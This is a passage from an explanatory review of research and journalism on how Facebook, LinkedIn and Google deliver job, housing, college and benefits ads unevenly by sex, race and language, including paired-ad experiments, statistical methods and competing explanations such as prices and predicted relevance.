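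The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job: doctor, nurse, lawyer, secretary, preschool teacher, artificial intelligence developer, taxi driver, lumberjack, janitor, restaurant cashier and supermarket clerk. Each ad had its own text, headline and picture, and linked to the matching category on a real job site. For every job, the researchers made five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no one. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and with clicks as the objective.

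Across the five versions of each ad, the lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% men and an estimated 72% white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for the taxi ads was an estimated 75% Black. The audience for the janitor ads was more than 65% women and, by the same estimate, more than 75% Black. The lumber audience therefore differed from the supermarket audience by about 75 percentage points by sex, and from the taxi audience by about 47 points by race.

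Eleven jobs make 55 possible pairs, and a few could show a difference by chance. The researchers applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, and most of the differences remained significant.

Rival advertisers may well have paid more for some users than for others, but all eleven job ads competed for the same people at the same time. If only rivals' bids had mattered, every ad would have reached roughly the same mix of viewers, though not necessarily an even one. Something about the ads' content must have changed Facebook's choices. The ads differed in their words, pictures and links, so the job experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

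The people pictured in the ads probably affected delivery. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery algorithm is discriminating based on race, gender and age* (2022) describes later work in which researchers there found that delivery varied with who appeared in the ad. But the 2019 experiment used the same range of pictured people for each job, so the choice of models doesn't easily explain why ads for lumber work went to men and ads for supermarket work to women.

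The figures for race are less reliable than those for sex. White viewers of the job ads always came from the Raleigh and Wilmington regions and Black viewers from the others, so any regional difference in response to taxi or lumber work would have looked like a racial one. Running the ads side by side doesn't solve this, because the regional difference could vary from job to job. The figures for sex came directly from users' profiles, so they don't have this problem.

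Employers chose their audiences long before Facebook existed, for example by advertising in a magazine with mostly male readers. Ali and colleagues see two differences with Facebook. An employer who buys space in a general newspaper can be confident of reaching a broad audience, but choosing a broad audience in Facebook's settings doesn't guarantee one. And a woman can pick up a men's magazine to see its ads, but a Facebook user has no comparable way to see the ads the system has kept from her.

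### Housing ads

In the housing ads, the researchers varied whether the property was for rent or sale and whether it seemed to be a luxury home or one in need of repair. The ads linked to real listings in North Carolina. The researchers also ran a baseline ad with generic text and a link to Google. They ran each ad for 12 hours to audience A and to audience B so that differences between the regions would cancel out.

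The viewers of some housing ads were more than 72% Black, while those of others were as little as 51% Black. There was little difference by sex. The baseline ad's audience was also roughly 72% Black, so the ads at 51% were the ones shown to a smaller share of Black users than normal, even though their audiences were closest to an even split.

Many accounts of the study give housing figures more extreme than those in its final version. The version released in April 2019 reported audiences ranging from more than 85% white to more than 65% Black, and The Intercept repeated those numbers. In that version, some ads also showed a Black or a white family, and the researchers had not yet swapped the races between regions. The final version dropped the family pictures and added the swap, and the range shrank from about 50 percentage points to about 21.

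It isn't clear how much of the earlier range came from the pictures and how much from counting regional differences as racial ones. Even so, the revision is a reason for caution about the racial figures for the job ads, which never went through the same correction. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) drew on the earlier version when it reported that ads for homes for sale went to more white users and ads for rentals to more minority users, so the revision affects that finding too. In the final version, the researchers decline to say which features of their ads caused the skew.

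### Facebook's response

The paper appeared less than a week after HUD filed its charge against Facebook. A Facebook spokesperson told ProPublica that the company had declined, on privacy grounds, to give the agency data on who saw ads. That data could have settled the question directly, but the researchers had to work from phone numbers and voter rolls.

Facebook didn't challenge the study's results in its public reply. It told The Intercept that it stood "against discrimination in any form" and that its recent changes to targeting were "only a first step". It said it had been examining ad delivery with academics and civil rights experts and was "exploring more changes", but didn't name any. Facebook had already promised some of this in the settlement about two weeks earlier. Under the joint statement that the ACLU (2019) published, the plaintiffs also had the right to test whether the reforms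 worked.

### How far the findings reach

Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook's delivery can produce large differences between audiences when the targeting is identical. They didn't measure how often this happens. They wrote the ads themselves, chose jobs with familiar stereotypes and ran the ads in a single state. They acknowledged that other ads for lumberjacks might reach a different audience, but thought that real employers' ads were likely to show skew as well.

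Evidence on a larger scale came only in 2025, from Burtch and colleagues' analysis of Meta data. They describe the delivery of different ads to different audiences as intentional, because the algorithm looks for the ideal audience for each ad, and they don't regard it as a problem in itself. They were concerned that advertisers can't tell which of two ads works better when the ads reach different people. Ali and colleagues wanted to measure that difference in audiences.

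The experiments showed that software read the ads, but they did not show what data it had used to learn what men and women want. MIT Technology Review suggested that if minority users had clicked more on rental ads in the past, the model would find that pattern and keep applying it. The Intercept went further and argued that women click on ads for secretarial jobs because Facebook shows them little else. Both accounts are plausible, but the experiments do not favor either one.

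Ali and colleagues called their results skew and did not claim that skew is always wrong. They considered the job and housing results "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense", which leaves room for a defence. Facebook could argue, for example, that it showed each job to the people best qualified for it. That argument seems weak for supermarket cashiers and janitors, whose jobs usually require little formal training, but more credible for lumber work or nursing. The researchers couldn't test it because their generic ads named no employer and set no requirements. A test would need to compare ads for pairs of jobs that require the same qualifications, as a later study covered by The Intercept (2021) did.

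## Experiments that test the innocent explanations

US law lets employers target job ads by the qualifications a job requires, so a skew that follows qualifications may be lawful. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) looked for skew that qualifications couldn't explain. They advertised the same kind of work at two employers, one with a larger share of women on its staff. If a platform sorts people only by qualifications, both ads should reach the same mix of men and women. If it also uses data on who has worked for each company or clicked on its ads, the mixes may differ.

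### The same job at two employers

The cleanest of their three comparisons is between job ads for delivery drivers at Domino's, the pizza chain, and at Instacart, a grocery delivery service. In the figures the researchers used, men made up 98% of Domino's drivers, while more than half of Instacart's drivers were women. The Domino's figure came from a British pay report and the vacancies were in North Carolina, but the researchers needed the figure only to predict which ad would reach more men.

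For software engineering jobs, they chose Nvidia and Netflix. Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and made up 19% of all staff at Nvidia. For sales associate jobs, they chose a car dealer, Leith Automotive, and a jeweler, Reeds Jewelers. They had no staff figures for these two firms, so they used national statistics, in which women were 17.9% of sales staff at car dealerships and 62% at jewelry stores.

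Each ad linked to a real vacancy and showed the company's logo or a picture of its office. In February 2021, the researchers ran each pair at the same time on Facebook and LinkedIn, using three audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records. Each audience was roughly half men and half women. Every ad had a $50 budget. At first, the researchers used the "conversion" objective, with which the platform tries to show an ad to people likely to act on it, for example by applying.

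To decide whether two audiences really differed, they calculated

$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the audience sizes, and *s* is the share of women in both audiences combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance alone would produce. The researchers called a gap significant if *Z* passed 1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. Suppose each ad has 1,000 viewers, and women are 55% of one audience and 50% of the other. *Z* is then about 2.2, which is significant. With 500 viewers each, the same gap gives a *Z* of about 1.6, which is not significant.

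The table gives the number of trials, out of three, in which the two audiences differed significantly.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Facebook, conversion objective | Facebook, reach objective | LinkedIn, conversion objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 | 2 | 1 |

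In all nine Facebook trials with the conversion objective, the employer with more women on its staff got the audience with more women. Qualifications can't easily explain this if the paired jobs have the same requirements. Delivering pizza and delivering groceries seem to. The other pairs are less certain, since Nvidia designs chips and may need different programmers from Netflix, and selling cars may take different experience from selling jewelry. Qualifications might therefore explain the results for those pairs, but they can't easily explain the result for delivery drivers.

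### LinkedIn and Google

Only one of the nine LinkedIn trials was statistically significant, and only barely, with a *Z* of 2.15 for the sales jobs. Nine tests would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time even if LinkedIn delivered every ad evenly. The researchers call the direction of this result surprising, but they describe the direction they had predicted (more women for the jewelry ad), so it's unclear which way the result actually went.

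The other eight trials don't prove that LinkedIn's delivery was even. LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the sex of viewers, so the researchers listed only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half, then inferred sex from the county. LinkedIn withholds the county when two or fewer viewers live there. The researchers published full counts for one audience, where this rule removed between 31% and 44% of each ad's impressions and left 305 to 512 usable ones. With that few, a gap smaller than about six to eight percentage points would not have counted as significant. Women made up 49% of the usable impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. That difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance.

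LinkedIn may therefore have had a modest skew that the experiment missed. A skew as clear as Facebook's is unlikely, since Facebook's scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more. The result is also nearly six years old, and LinkedIn may have changed its system since.

Corpus and Koenecke provide newer evidence from outside Meta. They studied a US state's Google Search ads for a small-business website between April and November 2024. Google showed the ads disproportionately to users it had labelled male, although the state wanted an even split. Because this was a real campaign rather than a paired test, the imbalance could have come from who was searching or what rival advertisers were paying, as well as from Google's predictions.

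### When the employer asks only for views

Another possible innocent explanation is that the skew results from the employer's choice of the conversion objective. If men are more likely than women to apply after seeing a Domino's ad, a platform told to find applicants will show it to more men.

In their job study, Imana and colleagues ran the Facebook ads again with the "reach" objective, which aims only for views. The gap between the paired audiences shrank for all three jobs but was still significant in seven of the nine trials. The employer's choice of objective probably adds to the skew, but it doesn't account for all of it. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the researchers ran the two sets of ads at different times. Ali and colleagues had already found, in their test with transparent images, that Facebook sorted viewers by image content under this objective too.

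These Facebook figures predate late 2023, when Meta began applying its system for reducing skew in housing ads to job ads as well. The gaps in job ad delivery may now be smaller in the United States. Imana and colleagues have since run paired opportunity ads with that system in place.

### Colleges

Meta's system covers ads for housing, employment and credit, but not education, even though an ad for a degree can matter as much to a person's career as a job ad. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta delivers education ads differently by race. They ran all their ads between April 2023 and April 2024, after the system launched.

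The researchers started from a difference in enrollment. In 2022, Black students made up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that had far fewer Black students:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
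| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |

All six colleges offered part-time online degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more, so a user's school record or home town should have mattered little. All six already advertised on Meta, so its algorithm had data to learn from.

The first ads showed a campus or a logo, with the same headline about enrolling in an online degree. Each ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget, with visits to the college's website as the objective. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The researchers inferred viewers' race from their region, as Ali and colleagues had done, then repeated every test with the races swapped between regions.

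In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad did. The difference was significant in five. The exception was one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair whose student bodies differ least. In one of the Strayer tests, the gap was 7 percentage points.

The researchers then used the colleges' own ads. The for-profit colleges' ads more often pictured Black people and the public colleges' ads more often pictured white people, so the researchers chose examples that fitted this pattern. The gap widened for all three pairs and was now significant for each. In one test of Strayer and Colorado State, it reached 11 points. These gaps are much smaller than those between lumber and taxi ads in 2019, but the products here were close substitutes.

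A last round used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry's ad and 44% for Colorado State's. The gap was significant for two of the three pairs. These ads were again the colleges' own and showed people, so the results combine the effect of the college with the effect of the picture.

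Black users saw relatively more of the ads for colleges that may serve them worse, whereas the usual worry with job ads is that a group sees too few. The researchers cite studies in which students at for-profit colleges defaulted on loans more often, and earned less, than comparable students elsewhere. A regulator who only counted the college ads that Black users saw could mistake this pattern for good access. The skew also matches the history of for-profit colleges, which have disproportionately aimed their recruitment at racial minorities. If Meta's algorithm learned from the results of that recruitment, a college that now chose a balanced audience would still reach a skewed one.

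The researchers predicted the direction in advance and tested only for it, which lowered the Z-score needed for significance from 1.96 to 1.64. Their results remained significant under a stricter threshold that corrected for the number of tests. But a paired test measures only the gap between two ads, so it can't establish whether Meta showed Strayer's ad to unusually many Black users or Colorado State's to unusually few.

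The percentage for a single ad doesn't mean much on its own. When the researchers used Florida and North Carolina instead of regions within one state, an ad for a for-profit college reached an audience that was 52% Black in one test and 70% Black after they reversed which race came from which state. Location alone seems to have changed the figure by more than the effect they were measuring. Comparing the paired ads largely removes this problem.

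In 2026, Corpus and Koenecke reported that education was still not among the ad categories that Meta requires advertisers to declare. Advertisers can declare other kinds of ads under one of those categories so that Meta adjusts how it delivers them. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has sued Meta over its delivery of college ads.

### The people in the picture

In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) at Northeastern University tested whether the choice of model for an ad's photograph, which an advertiser may regard as a matter of taste, affects who sees the ad. They used 100 stock photos, five for every combination of two sexes, two races and five age groups from child to elderly. Each photo appeared in the same ad, which linked to a career guide on project management.

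The researchers ran the ads to voters from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women in each age group. Each photo ran twice, once to Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, and once with the races swapped. Ads that pictured a Black person reached audiences that were 73.8% Black on average, compared with 56.3% for ads that pictured a white person. Using a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of race, sex and age, the researchers estimated that picturing a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by 18 percentage points.

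Photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, and Facebook's software might have reacted to those. So the researchers generated artificial faces and altered each to look older or younger, Black or white, male or female, while keeping the pose and background nearly the same. They showed these ads only to users under 45. The effect of a Black face was 23 points, close to the 25 points found for stock photos in that age group. Making a face look female also tended to give it a bigger smile, so the method wasn't perfect.

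The effect of the pictured person's sex depended on the audience's age. Among users of all ages, ads that pictured women did not reach significantly more women than ads that pictured men, partly because men over 55 received a disproportionate number of the ads with younger women. Among users under 45, picturing a woman raised women's share of the audience by 8 percentage points with stock photos and 14 with artificial faces.

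The researchers then placed artificial adult faces on backgrounds for the same eleven jobs that Ali and colleagues had advertised. Picturing a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by about 10 points on average (14 points for female faces and 7 for male ones). When a lumber ad showed a Black man, 55% of its audience was Black, compared with 28% when it showed a white man. The sex of the person pictured made no measurable difference to these ads. The type of job still strongly influenced the audience, whoever was pictured.

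Each ad had a budget of only $2 to $3.50, and the job ads averaged about 250 impressions, so the percentages for individual ads, including the lumber ads, are rough. The averages over dozens of ads are more reliable. All the ads had clicks as their objective, so the results may not apply to an advertiser that asks only for views.

Income could innocently explain the racial effect, because Black and white voters in the sample tended to live in areas with different poverty rates. The researchers tried to remove this difference by rebuilding the audience so that the poverty rates of the groups' zip codes matched. Picturing a Black person in an ad still raised the Black share of the people who saw it by 8 percentage points. The effect had been 18 points before the change, but the drop shouldn't be attributed to poverty, because Facebook rejected many of the ads this time, leaving only 24 photos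 to analyze.

An employer who pictures a white man by default may therefore be steering its ad away from Black users without knowing it. Employers can't target by race, but they can choose whom to picture, which gives them some control over who sees the ad. For US job ads, the 2022 figures may now be too high because they predate Meta's adjustments.

### Audiences built without protected traits

Under its 2019 settlement, Facebook removed sex, age and similar traits from its lookalike tool and called the new version Special Ad Audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that this barely changed the balance of sexes and ages in the resulting audiences. They also checked race, which was harder because Facebook gives advertisers no figures for it.

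The researchers gave each version of the tool a list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina, and then a list of 10,000 white voters. Facebook estimates how many people an ad can reach, and the estimate changes when an advertiser excludes a group. From these changes, they worked out how many of a larger set of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters were in each new audience.

| Starting list | Tool | Share of reachable Black voters included | Share of reachable white voters included |
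|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad Audience | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test, removing the traits didn't narrow the racial gap. When the researchers repeated it with 20 other lists for each race, the gap was slightly smaller with Special Ad Audiences but remained. They call the result suggestive, because most people in the new audiences weren't on the voter lists and their race was unknown.

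To test how the tool could affect an employer's recruiting, the researchers simulated Facebook seeking people similar to its own staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They built one Special Ad Audience from these employees and another from random Americans, then ran the same general job ad to both. Men made up 88% of the viewers in the first audience and 54% in the second. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of viewers in the first and 15% in the second. An employer that relied on the tool to avoid bias would have reproduced its workforce's gender and age imbalance in the audience for its ad.

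Delivery could then add a second skew that even a perfectly balanced targeting tool would not have prevented. The researchers ran ads for supermarket and artificial intelligence jobs to the audience based on random Americans, which they expected to be roughly balanced. The viewers of the supermarket ad were 72% women, while the viewers of the artificial intelligence ad were 66% men.

Meta has since withdrawn Special Ad Audiences, so these numbers no longer describe a tool that anyone can use.

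### Errors in inferred race

A defender of the platforms could also blame apparent racial skew on bad data. Most US states don't publish voters' race, so auditors there have to guess it, often from surnames and addresses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) measured how often such guesses are wrong. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, half of those labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those labelled white were Black.

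Such errors mix the two groups together, which makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 8% of Black users and 12% of everyone else, and a second ad to 10% of both. With accurate lists of equal size, Black users would make up 40% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's. With the error rates from North Carolina, the first figure would appear as about 47%, so an auditor would see a gap of 3 points where the real one is 10. If the platform treated the groups equally, the auditor would correctly find no gap, because the errors affect both ads alike.

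The researchers proved both results for a model in which the platform's skew follows people's true race. But guesses about race depend partly on addresses, and if a platform's predictions also follow neighborhoods, it might treat mislabelled people much like the group they were mistaken for. The errors might then shrink the measured gap less than they do in the model, or even enlarge it. The researchers checked their method on simulated ads, which don't show how real platforms behave.

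The college and picture experiments avoided most of this problem because voters had stated their own race when they registered. The remaining errors come mainly from outdated records and from people who travel or move. Kaplan and colleagues used two whole states that don't border each other, which cut the share of viewers they couldn't place to less than 1%, compared with about 10% in Ali and colleagues' study. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the racial gaps that Kaplan and colleagues found.

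### What users find relevant

The most durable explanation is that people see the ads that interest them. On this view, predicting interest spares users from ads they would ignore and gets advertisers more responses for their money. If more women than men want to drive for Instacart, an even split would show the ad to some uninterested men instead of interested women. The platform would be reflecting people's preferences and wouldn't need to consider anyone's sex.

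None of these experiments rules out real differences in interest between groups. The researchers could choose jobs and colleges with similar requirements, but they couldn't hold interest constant, because they saw neither Facebook's predictions nor the reactions of people who never received the ads. Women may really be more likely to click on an Instacart ad than on a Domino's one. Black users may be more familiar with Strayer, where most students are Black. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim about qualifications than against the claim about relevance.

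Experiments partly weaken the explanation that skewed delivery simply reflects differences in what men and women are interested in. When Ali and colleagues tested bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, the skew appeared from the start of delivery, before viewers could respond. Facebook was therefore acting on a prediction about a group, which can be wrong for many of its members. LinkedIn also scores ads by predicted performance, yet its delivery showed no clear skew for the same jobs. This suggests that predicting interest may not require as large a gender skew as Facebook's, although LinkedIn has different users and different data about them.

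An ad can also be "relevant" in the sense that a user is likely to click on it, even if the user isn't interested in what it offers. Employers and colleges need it to be relevant in the sense that the user is interested in the job or the course. Older men received many of the ads that pictured young women, and all of those ads linked to a guide on project management. Perhaps those men were more likely to click, but it's hard to believe that a young woman's face in the ad indicated which of them wanted a career in project management.

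Even an accurate prediction may reflect past unfairness. If for-profit colleges spent years recruiting Black students, Black users would have more past contact with those colleges, and a model could correctly predict that they would click on the colleges' ads more often. Delivering ads based on that prediction would continue the colleges' earlier targeting. Whether this kind of relevance can legally justify a disparity is a separate question.

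Showing both ads in a pair to randomly chosen users would test this directly. An outside advertiser can't do this by buying ads, because Facebook chooses who sees them even under the reach objective.

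## What real campaigns show

In the paired-ad experiments, researchers chose the jobs, pictures and usually the place. Employers, charities and public agencies advertise for their own reasons, in many countries and on many platforms, so their campaigns can show whether skew also arises in ordinary use.

A single real campaign has no paired ad to rule out competing explanations for a skewed audience. Suppose an employer runs one job ad in December and 60% of its viewers are men. The platform may have predicted that men were more likely to click, but gift retailers may also have been bidding heavily for women that month, or the employer may have aimed the ad at people interested in trucks.

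### Employers who would have hired anyone

Facebook's public Ad Library gives the age and sex of the people who saw certain ads. In December 2019, nine months after Facebook agreed to stop employers from targeting by sex or age, ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* used this data to examine real job ads.

Dolese Bros., a construction supplier in Oklahoma, struggled to find truck drivers and said it would gladly hire more women. Its video ad reached more than 20,000 people in ten days, and 87% of them were men. Lifewater International, a Christian charity that didn't want to target by age or sex, advertised an engineering job, and almost 70% of the people the ad reached were men.

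The advertisers' own choices may explain part of this. Dolese's video featured a male driver, and the company had targeted interests it thought would appeal to people in that line of work. A Chicago branch of the International Union of Operating Engineers showed female members in its apprenticeship ads. About two-thirds of the audience were still men, but the union had also aimed the ads at people interested in construction. The archive doesn't include targeting settings, so ProPublica relied on what advertisers told it.

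An ad for a summer internship in Congress, run by the Muslim Public Affairs Council, reached an audience that was 73% men, even though its video featured young men and women and far more women than men apply to the program. This counts against the argument that skewed delivery merely follows people's interests, but doesn't refute it, because the people who apply for an internship may differ from the people who click on an ad for one. Young women may also have cost more to reach.

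ProPublica picked out striking examples, which don't show how common such audiences were. Some of the most extreme examples probably had nothing to do with delivery. A Californian plumbing company's job ad reached only men, which should be impossible unless the advertiser targets by sex. Advertisers could still target by sex if they didn't declare that their ad was for a job. When ProPublica bought dozens of undeclared housing and job ads, Facebook accepted most of them, including job ads aimed only at men under 40.

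### Untargeted job ads in six countries

Global Witness avoided this uncertainty by placing the ads itself. Two years after its British test, it advertised real vacancies in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), it asked Facebook only to limit the audience to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and chose the objective of reaching people likely to click.

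Across the six countries, 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic ads were men and 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads were women, according to the news site Ekklesia. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist ad but only 21% of the audience for a chef ad. In France, 88% of the people who saw the psychologist ad were women, and about three-quarters of those who saw the pilot ad were men.

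Global Witness didn't design these ads as paired experiments, but the ads within a country had the same targeting and objective, so comparing them is informative. The share of women in the audience differed by 76 percentage points between the Dutch receptionist and chef ads, about the same as the gap Ali and colleagues had found between lumber and supermarket jobs in the United States. The higher price of reaching women can't explain why the receptionist ad's audience was 97% women, just as it can't explain the audience for the British nursery nurse ad.

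The sorting varied by country. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* notes that only 39% of the people who saw the psychologist ad in India were women, and that the pilot ad in South Africa had a more balanced audience. Facebook may have learned different patterns in different countries. Or it might have more male users in India, in which case an audience that was 39% women could still be skewed towards women. Data from a second ad in India would help to settle this.

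Global Witness also found a possible skew by age. It reported that in 2019, only 3% of the people who saw one of Facebook's own British job ads were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's British users. The ad was an ordinary one from the archive, so Facebook's recruiters might have chosen a younger audience.

Meta responded to the 2023 results by pointing out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but Global Witness hadn't targeted its ads that way. Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch equality body later ruled against Meta in a case that grew out of these tests.

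### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

Delivery of the job ads mostly followed stereotypes about who does which work. Lambrecht and Tucker tested an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) that reached more men than women, and concluded that ad prices were a more likely cause than stereotypes.

Researchers worked with a small website that gave information about STEM careers. The ad contained a simple picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". They ran it on Facebook as a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, open to all men and women over 18. The website offered at most $0.20 per click and paused a campaign at the end of the day once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad. In 29 mostly wealthy countries, the ad was reaching too few people, so the website had to raise its bid to as much as $0.60.

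Men saw the careers ad about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times. The gap was widest in the middle of working life. Men aged 25 to 34 saw the ad 34% more often than women of the same age, and men aged 35 to 44 saw it 45% more often. These figures slightly understate the gap between the number of men and women who learned of the careers, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more times each than men did.

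Women received 44% of the impressions, and whether that counts as skew depends on the baseline. Lambrecht and Tucker cite figures in which women made up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but 44% of its profiles, so the ad looks heavily skewed by the first measure and balanced by the second. Active users seem the better comparison, since people have to be on the site for an auction to happen. But neither worldwide figure fits well, because the cap on viewers gave small countries almost as much weight as large ones. In the United States, 54% of users were women.

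The researchers considered whether Facebook had learned local prejudices about women's work. If so, the gap should have been larger in countries where women had fewer opportunities. But they found no significant relationship between World Bank data on women's employment, schooling and legal equality and the number of women the ad reached. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the equality index covered just 42 of the countries and the researchers grouped countries with missing data with those that had low scores.

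### Why women might see less of an ad they click on more

Women clicked on the ad 0.167% of the time and men 0.131% of the time. This appears to rule out the simplest explanation, that Facebook showed the ad to men because women ignored it.

Under the auction formula, with a bid of $0.20 per click and accurate predictions, a thousand impressions were worth about 33 cents when the viewers were women and 26 cents when they were men. The ad therefore started with an advantage of about 27% in auctions for women. Even if women were more likely to click, the ad would still lose a larger share of auctions for women than for men if other advertisers paid enough more for women to outweigh that advantage.

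Lambrecht and Tucker looked for signs that other advertisers paid more to reach women. In their own campaign, they had paid almost exactly the same per click for each sex, about 12 cents. But an advertiser with a fixed maximum bid never pays the high prices in the auctions it loses, so its costs may not reflect them. They therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each age group and sex in each country. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. The difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44, whom the ad had reached especially poorly compared with men.

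In data from an online retailer that ran identical ads for men and women, women who clicked were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, so it could make sense for the retailer to pay more for their clicks. By paying more for women's clicks, shops selling toothbrush holders and picture frames may have affected who learned about careers in engineering, without knowing that the careers ad existed.

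In the ad auction, the people who miss out are more expensive to reach, so an advertiser saves money by leaving them out. This reverses the incentive in Gary Becker's well-known argument that competition should discourage employers from discriminating, because a firm willing to hire the people others reject can pay them less.

However, the click rates don't fully distinguish the effect of price from that of prediction. If Facebook had underestimated women's interest in the ad, it would have shown it only to the women who seemed most likely to click, and they might well have clicked more often than the men. High prices for reaching women would have selected interested women in the same way. So women's higher click rate makes it unlikely that Facebook was simply responding to their lack of interest, but it is compatible with either high prices or mistaken predictions. The recommended bids favor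 the price explanation, though Lambrecht and Tucker call that evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". The budget experiment by Ali and colleagues also supports the price explanation, since their ads reached a larger share of women when the budget was larger.

### The same ad on other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on Google's network of websites, on Instagram and on Twitter. Men saw more of the ads on all three. The cost per thousand impressions below is calculated from the click rates and prices they published or, for Twitter, from total spending.

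| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Click rate, women | Click rate, men | Cost per 1,000 impressions, women | Cost per 1,000 impressions, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 44% | 0.167% | 0.131% | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Google | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% | $3.42 | $1.84 |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% | $4.70 | $5.61 |
| Twitter | 44% | Not available | Not available | $0.59 | $0.71 |

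The Google results fit the price explanation well. Women were much more likely than men to click, but showing them an ad cost nearly twice as much, and they saw fewer ads.

On Instagram, by contrast, showing the ad to women cost slightly less than showing it to men. A woman's click cost more ($1.74, against $0.95 for a man's) only because women clicked less often. Lambrecht and Tucker took the higher price per click as a sign that women were more expensive to reach. The pattern looks more like a platform showing the ad to the people it predicts will click, although the women's click rate is based on only about four clicks. On Twitter, too, impressions cost less for women. The campaign may have missed the expensive auctions for women on both platforms, so these prices don't rule out competition as a cause. Together, the four tests provide stronger evidence that the ad tends to reach men than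 they do for any single explanation.

### Food benefits and Spanish speakers

Ad costs can also skew who sees an ad by language. GetCalFresh, an online service built by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food benefits (formerly food stamps) and finds many applicants through Google Search ads. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but under Google's default budget allocation, Spanish speakers made up about 7% of the people who applied through the ads.

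Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues compared the cost of English and Spanish ads for GetCalFresh in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2020). They ran the two campaigns in alternating four-hour blocks so that GetCalFresh wouldn't bid against itself. When they asked Google to get as many applications as possible, each application cost 3.8 times as much through the Spanish campaign as through the English one. When they gave Google a target price per application, the ratio was 1.4. The choice between these two automatic bidding settings thus had a large effect on the extra cost of including Spanish speakers.

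With the first setting, a daily budget of about $400 would bring in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers if spent entirely on English ads, or 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers if spent entirely on Spanish ads. The researchers assumed that a mixed budget would give proportional results. GetCalFresh would then need to spend roughly 42% of the budget on Spanish ads to make Spanish speakers 23% of applicants, and total applications would fall from 39 a day to about 31.

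Koenecke and colleagues couldn't tell why the Spanish ads cost more. Fewer people may have been searching in Spanish, or Google may have misjudged the quality of the Spanish ads. The shortfall is measured in completed applications, so it doesn't reflect ad delivery alone. Some Spanish speakers may have seen the ad but decided not to apply, perhaps because they feared that applying would affect their immigration status. The comparison with the local population still matters to GetCalFresh, which aims to help eligible people, including those who cost more to find.

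The researchers then asked Americans how they would make this trade-off. They recruited Democrats and Republicans online, and 1,532 passed checks that they were paying attention and understood the question. Each person compared pairs of possible results, such as more applications in total versus fewer with a larger share from Spanish speakers. Some saw trade-offs based on the San Diego costs, and others saw invented trade-offs.

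An estimated 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans most preferred the option with the most applications in the smaller of the two San Diego trade-offs, and 27% and 48% did in the larger one. Most people in both parties would therefore have given up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. But when asked whether to help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most chose the English speakers. People seem to judge the overall make-up of a program differently from a choice between individuals, so the wording of such a survey can change the results.

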